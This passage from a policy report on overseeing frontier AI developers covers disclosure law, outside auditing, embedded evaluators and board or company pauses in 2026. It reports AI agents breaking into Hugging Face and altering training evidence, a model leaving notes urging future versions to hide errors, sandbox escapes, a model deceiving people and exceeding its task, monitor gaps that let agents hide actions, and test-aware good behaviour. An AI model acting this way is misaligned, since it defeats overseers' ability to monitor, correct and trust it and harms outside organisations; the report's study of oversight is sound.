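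The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. As of December 2026, Congress appears to have passed neither a disclosure law for frontier developers nor a law that overrides California's and New York's. The White House accord leaves both state laws in place.

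### Why "material" means material to investors

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require listed companies to make further disclosures to investors. Two of these rules, adopted in 2009 after the financial crisis, seem directly relevant to the problem in this report.

Item 402(s) of the SEC's Regulation S-K covers pay practices for all employees, not only executives. A company must discuss these practices if the risks they create are "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. One of the SEC's examples is a bonus for completing a task when the resulting risk lasts much longer, and a launch bonus fits that description. But a company that decides its pay practices don't reach the threshold need not disclose anything, so readers can't tell how carefully it considered the question.

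Item 407(h) requires a company to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. The description appears in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before they vote for directors, so Anthropic's first description should come with its first annual meeting as a listed company. It can be general, so a company may report that its audit committee reviews major risks without saying whether the committee can stop a training run.

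American securities law treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court has said that for uncertain events, materiality depends on both the probability and the size of the effect on the company. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and its AI agent does $500 million of damage to a group of hospitals. If the hospitals can't prove their case, investors may lose nothing. If they recover the full amount, the company loses 0.03% of its value. The event could still be material if customers left or a regulator suspended the product, but the harm to the hospitals doesn't make it material by itself.

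Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is an example of disclosure under this standard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the document warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing then describes the consequence for investors, warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage Anthropic's brand, business and financial results.

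Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may cost them money and that they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. A board that investors can't easily replace might protect outsiders, but the prospectus has to present it as a risk.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the dangers were "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk. thezvi thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Long lists of risks are routine in such filings, partly because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. Anthropic submitted a draft to the SEC confidentially in June, so the regulator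 could comment on it for months before the public saw it. The SEC's review covers what investors need to know, not whether the models are safe.

Securities law is more useful for known incidents. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing privacy failures as a possible risk when, they alleged, it had already found one. A developer that knows its model has broken into other companies therefore takes a legal risk if it describes such attacks as merely possible. Anthropic's prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

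A separate SEC rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems and data. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been listed in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, but OpenAI might not have had to report that its agents carried it out.

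### Britain's declaration on controls

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years from January 2026, a board should state publicly whether its company's "material controls" worked. According to Mondaq, the declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. The board must describe any controls that failed and what it is doing about them. A company can depart from the code if it explains why.

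An AI developer's board could include the software that detects bypassed security checks in its list of material controls. If auditors found that the software missed a third of the bypasses, as in the earlier example, the board would have to admit that the control hadn't worked or explain why it didn't belong on the list.

But each board chooses which controls to list. The regulator suggests including controls over threats to the company's business model or solvency, misleading reports to investors, fraud and critical IT risks. Controls over harm to outsiders are included only if that harm creates one of these risks or the directors choose to add them. Auditors check whether the declaration conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit, but they don't test it. The equivalent American rule covers only controls over financial reporting, but at large companies an auditor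 has to give an opinion on them.

Directors also have a reason not to admit failure. Under a British law on preventing fraud, a company can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures, and Mondaq warns that this would be difficult if the company had declared a relevant control ineffective. None of the leading frontier developers has its main listing in London, so for now the provision on declarations is a model to copy. Most companies will publish their first declarations in 2027, so it is too early to know how many boards will report a failure.

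### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The most relevant evidence comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act required listed mine owners to include their safety records in financial reports, although the records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines that had other owners. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. The result is encouraging because unsafe mines mainly harm workers, not shareholders, and because the information wasn't new. Putting it in front of investors and executives seems to have made a difference.

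The evidence that displaying restaurant hygiene grades reduces illness is less reliable than it first looked. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles required restaurants to display their grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case, found no convincing sign of a benefit, and attributed much of the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak just before the grades came in.

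The mining result supports publishing standard counts of incidents, such as break-ins by a company's AI agents, more than publishing training objectives, because mine injuries are easy to count and compare. Reward formulas are hard to compare, and most investors wouldn't know how to use them.

There is little evidence for AI beyond individual cases. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The group could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework and the law obliged the company to follow it. The same obligation gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

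### The companies' case for secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Both reasons have some force. A developer may spend millions of dollars finding out which combination of reward signals works, and a rival could quickly copy it once it was published. Publishing what a monitoring system looks for would help attackers avoid detection. Future models might also learn from that information, because developers train them on public text.

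Companies can also argue that disclosure makes employees less candid in internal documents. If an engineer's list of a reward signal's flaws may end up in a lawsuit, a lawyer will probably advise the engineer to write less, and directors would lose information they now have.

These arguments mostly concern publishing technical details. They are weaker against confidential disclosure to a regulator, although regulators can also leak information or have it stolen. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, provided they describe the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years. The arguments hardly apply to disclosures about governance, because a rival gains nothing from knowing that a board committee can halt a release or that the head of testing gets no launch bonus.

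### Who learns what

The SEC column applies only to listed companies, so it does not cover OpenAI. The reporting deadlines in the European column apply to companies that have signed the code.

| | EU act and code | California | New York, from 2027 | SEC rules | British declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Authorities, on request; signatories also send the AI Office a general account of training | No specific duty | No specific duty | Public, only if material to investors | No specific duty |
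| Staff pay | No routine disclosure; the code treats incentives as a sign of risk culture | No duty | No duty | Public, for top executives; wider pay practices only if likely to harm the company materially | Not covered, unless the board counts a pay control as material |
| Committee powers | AI Office sees who oversees risk; the public may get a summary | Public, in a general account of internal governance | Public, in a similar account | Public, in a yearly account of the board's role in risk oversight | Public, in an account of how the board reviewed controls |
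| Known incidents | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | State emergency office, within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent | State, within 72 hours | Public, if material to investors | Public, if a material control failed |

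## Can anyone outside check what a model was trained to do?

Developers write most of these disclosures about themselves, and readers can't easily tell which are careful and which are misleading. Investors once had the same problem with company accounts, and governments responded by making listed companies hire outside auditors. AI training would likewise need assurance from an outsider, meaning an independent party's conclusion, with a stated level of confidence, that a claim is true or a control works. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. But nobody can yet give an opinion on a training objective that provides as much assurance as an auditor's opinion on a balance sheet.

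### Auditing accounts and auditing training

Suppose a company's accounts show that customers owe it $40 million. Accounting rules define when an order counts as money owed. The auditor takes a sample of invoices, compares them with delivery records and writes directly to customers to ask what they owe. If their answers and the rest of her evidence agree with the accounts, she signs an opinion in standard wording that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. If she was careless, investors may be able to sue her firm, and a regulator can fine it.

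Now suppose a developer claims that its coding agent lost reward whenever it bypassed a security check.

| Step | Accounts | Training | Is there a settled equivalent for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Customers owe $40 million | Every bypass cost the agent reward | Partly, but developers choose what to claim and how precisely |
| Standard | Accounting rules | A definition of a bypass and of an adequate penalty | No |
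| Evidence | Invoices, bank records, customers' replies | Reward code, training logs, saved copies of the model | The records usually exist, but auditors have to negotiate access |
| Test | Sampling under published auditing standards | Searching logs, planting bypasses, testing the model | Methods exist, but there is no agreed procedure or pass mark |
| Opinion | Standard wording with a known level of confidence | A report in the evaluator's own words | No |
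| Liability | Lawsuits, fines and bans | Mostly whatever the contract provides | No |

An auditor needs a standard to say whether a result is good enough, and developers' safety frameworks don't provide one. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If an auditor finds that an agent bypassed 20 checks in 1,000 tasks, she can't tell whether that counts as "severe".

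Evidence about a training run is also harder to check independently than financial evidence, because nearly all of it sits on the developer's computers. A financial auditor can often compare a company's accounts with records kept by its banks and customers. AI agents may be able to alter some of the evidence about training, as a few did during the Hugging Face incident.

### What access does an auditor need?

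An auditor could test whether the developer used the training objective it stated, whether the finished model behaves accordingly, or whether the company's controls work. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. In the earlier example of the coding agent, the penalty for a bypass would have been high enough if the software had caught every bypass, but it missed a third of them. An auditor who read only the formula would have confirmed the stated objective without noticing that bypassing still increased the agent's expected reward.

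To check a model's stated training objective, an auditor needs the reward code, the raters' instructions, every change to either, and logs of the scores the model actually received. The auditor can't work out the reward formula by querying the finished model or from its weights alone.

The auditor also has to check that nobody has altered the records. When the training run starts, the developer could give a third party a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor could later recompute the hashes to confirm that the files are unchanged. To check that the run used those files, she could take two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), repeat the training between them and compare the result with the later checkpoint. Repeating the training uses expensive computing power, and the results may not match exactly because of small random differences.

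Apollo Research will get some of this access at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs along with the available reasoning and rewards, and query access to intermediate checkpoints. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so Apollo could confirm what one run rewarded without learning about another.

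**The model's behaviour.** An auditor who can only send queries can disprove a claim with one clear counterexample, but she will find it much harder to show that none exists. Access to the model's raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints and weights gives her more ways to look for one. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who saw only the finished model's answers could easily have missed this.

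To check a company's controls, an auditor needs access to staff and records more than to the model. She has to interview staff, see which activities the monitors cover, read incident reports, and plant failures to find out whether anyone notices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on its model.

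### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how much access matters in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model an objective that it would conceal, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models that predict human raters' preferences. Marks and colleagues invented 52 quirks for these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to deny having this objective. The model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggested it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

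Four teams each had three days to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that got the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. In later work, Marks and colleagues found that the model sometimes revealed its objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained to conceal the objective only on its own side.

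The result supports giving auditors deep access, but four teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the quirks. A real objective might emerge from thousands of small rewards, with no document describing it. Every team also knew there was something to find, so the experiment can't show how often auditors would clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

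Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test in *AuditBench* (2026), with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The auditors were AI agents with various tools. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agents reach the right answer, often because the agents used them badly or misread the results. Models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues had started with such documents, so their model may have been an easy case.

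### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way in a test as it does in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave well only when it recognises a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded caution in situations that look like tests. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI as showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

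The cost to an auditor is easy to calculate. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that n independent tests find nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. But if the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 provide evidence, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognises 98%, only six provide evidence, and the limit is 39%. She usually won't know what share the model recognises, so she can't fix the problem just by running more tests.

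An auditor can make tests more realistic, or study records of real work inside the company, where there was no test for the model to detect. She can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. Studying the records and reading the reasoning both require access that ordinary customers don't have.

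### Who should pay the auditor?

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old arrangement. In the other group, they changed four things:

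- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so plants no longer paid them.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they visited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This matters for people outside the company because the neighbours who breathed the air had no say in choosing the auditor.

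The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish plants, and without that power, more accurate reports might have changed little.

AI evaluators face a similar temptation. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would reduce its chance of a new contract from 90% to 50%. The report would cost it an expected $800,000. If evaluators were assigned at random and paid from a common pool, the evaluator would lose no money by annoying the developer.

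Some evaluators already refuse payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that the organization takes no compensation for its assessments, although companies supply access and computing credits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Developers can still choose their evaluators, however, and a nonprofit that depends on access for its research still has a reason not to offend the company that grants it.

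Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the people who manage the partnership may still want a favorable report.

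The Gujarat system would be hard to copy exactly. Few evaluators are qualified, and random assignment could send a biosecurity specialist to check reward code. Repeating an investigation of a model is also much harder than repeating a pollution measurement. One way to check AI auditors would be to give them a mix of harmless models and models with known hidden objectives, like the one Marks and colleagues built. An auditor's pay could depend partly on telling them apart.

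### METR's investigations

METR's August 2026 review at OpenAI worked somewhat like an accident investigation. METR could check parts of OpenAI's account of the attack, but it could not check OpenAI's account of what training had rewarded, because the review left out earlier training. METR has since begun investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide reports that METR's proposed method for incidents includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

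METR also tried regular reviews that don't depend on an accident or a release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, so readers had to trust that the omitted information wouldn't have changed the report's conclusions.

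### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or longer but doesn't answer to its management. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

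Anthropic gives METR its most generous terms. The company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. A headline about an independent evaluator could refer to any of these arrangements, so readers need to know which tier the evaluator is in.

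OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to check for subversion, in training and afterwards.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
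- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work.

None of these tasks, as announced, covers staff pay or promotion. An evaluator might find that a reward signal encouraged a model to bypass security checks, but would have no clear mandate to ask whether an employee's bonus depended on the same measure.

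The access is also narrower than an employee's. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest others. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

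Her complaint matters most when evaluators check controls. Approved employees can explain how a monitoring system should work, but casual messages may show that engineers routinely switched it off. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect private conversations and trade secrets, but a company that chooses both the evaluators and the people they can interview has considerable influence over what they find.

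In its pilot, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation board. It can also take access disputes to that committee. Directors should therefore receive evidence, unedited by management, about models that the public may not hear of for months. A committee with the power to halt a release could act on that evidence.

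### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic's work with METR goes beyond what its policy requires. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if both of these conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research.
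- The public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide alone that the redactions meet the second condition. The trust can also demand a review at any time, though that review may stay private. It must approve the reviewer, which gives people with no financial interest in Anthropic some control over who checks the company's work.

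The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. However, they receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Management will normally have decided by then, so the review can more easily embarrass the company or influence its next decision than stop the current one.

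Reviews like these differ so much that readers need a common scale. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such a scale would stop a developer from presenting a six-week pilot as a full audit. The scale doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so an audit could rank high on it and still find that the company is doing something dangerous.

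### A standards body planned by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write some of the missing standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, gave a target date of late 2026 or early 2027.

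李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation could matter a great deal, because an auditor who might lose the right to work for any major developer would have a reason to be careful, even without the threat of lawsuits.

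Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers. SAFA would be weaker than FINRA. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA itself. The developers plan to launch SAFA without government oversight, and a member that disliked a ruling might leave.

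The body might also be too close to the companies and their evaluators. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR, which might seek accreditation, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. People with the right expertise often have such ties, so strict rules about when they must step aside would be more realistic than banning them.

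Meta opposes the idea and believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Such a body could also harm competition, because established developers could write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies' requests for exemptions from competition law, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

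Governments are working on standards too. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help develop practices that could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose them. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, backed by a regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and no threshold for which companies it would cover.

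### Audit bills in Illinois and California

Senate Bill 315 in Illinois would add an outside audit to the kind of disclosure that California already requires. A large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety framework. The audit would mainly test the company's controls. For example, if the framework requires a risk officer to approve every change to a reward formula, the auditor can look for unapproved changes, but she has no standard for checking reward formulas if the framework never mentions them. The developer would also hire the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

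As originally written, California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could have used a certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or damage to property. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without the state having to write technical rules. But it would also have shifted risk onto outsiders. If a certified model broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital might have had to bear a loss that it could otherwise have recovered from the developer. Certifiers might also have competed for customers by being lenient, unless the attorney general withdrew their authorisation.

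Assembly Bill 1405, also from California and proposed in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would publish information about the auditors and accept reports of misconduct. An engineer who saw an auditor ignore missing training logs, for example, could report it to the agency. The bill would not itself require any developer to have an audit, so its effect would depend on other laws.

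## What happened when someone tried to stop or delay a model?

An auditor can report a fault, but only someone with authority over the company can stop the work. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, who returned within days. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. Those pauses are good evidence that developers can stop, but much weaker evidence that boards made them do so.

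### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as board chair. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for directors to do their job, but gave no examples. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

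The directors' legal position was strong. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its independent directors owned no shares in it, so they had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

The four directors who dismissed Altman had little support inside the company. Murati, whom they appointed interim chief executive, campaigned for his return. Emmett Shear replaced her after two days and threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their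 shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and only D'Angelo of the four directors kept his seat.

The staff had made it too damaging for the board to use its legal right. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled a company with almost no employees. Those employees could then have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who cared only about the public could reasonably have concluded that giving in was safer.

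### Broken trust or safety?

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

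OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The board that received it had taken office as part of Altman's return, so it had an interest in the outcome. It then expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat. Still, the summary doesn't entirely favor Altman, because WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately.

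Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered by citing the review's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

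The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner claimed that the board could not believe its chief executive, including on safety, not that it had been trying to stop a dangerous product. When directors get most of their knowledge about safety from one person and stop trusting that person, they lose their main source of information about the risks. But this board didn't try to stop a particular model, so the case can't show how a board fares when it does.

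The staff revolt over the dismissal of OpenAI's popular chief executive suggests that the board might have found a smaller power easier to use. Delaying one release would have threatened nobody's job and given staff much less reason to revolt. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power to delay a release.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had an opportunity to stop its hacking evaluations before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders involved lacked information that would have given them a reason to. In late May 2026, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the server that hosted the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the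 evaluations, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one at a time as it secured them. It did this in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest run.

OpenAI's reasons for the pause are slightly unclear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company's safety framework had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached the "Critical" level, and that OpenAI thought Astra might have reached it. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the pause followed that incident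 and was meant to harden its training systems. The framework commitment and the incident probably both contributed to the decision.

It is even harder to tell who decided on the delay. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Neither OpenAI's announcement of 18 August nor *Path to Astra* mentions the board or the Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, management makes such decisions and the committee oversees them, so management most likely made this one. The committee may have approved it, insisted on it or heard about it afterwards. The government doesn't appear to have ordered the delay. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

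The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of the delay. Toner welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it voluntarily or are required to. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, so fewer experienced people remained to argue for more time.

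### A second pause in September

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

The pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The exercise was clearly worth doing, but it also showed that the August work had left serious gaps and that OpenAI had restarted its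 largest run before finding them.

OpenAI alone judged whether it had met its condition for restarting. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, had published a review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

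### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI researchers. In internal tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor had. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its authorised task without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

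Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain explained that developers have to balance staying within the task against avoiding what the company calls laziness, meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at staying within the task, much as the multitask model predicts.

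OpenAI had released its GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time it acted on such doubts. Its promise after GPT-4o to let behavioural problems block a launch may explain the change. But OpenAI had also just disclosed another escape, and its president was due at the White House the next day. It had a commercial reason too, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. A harder test of the company's promise would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

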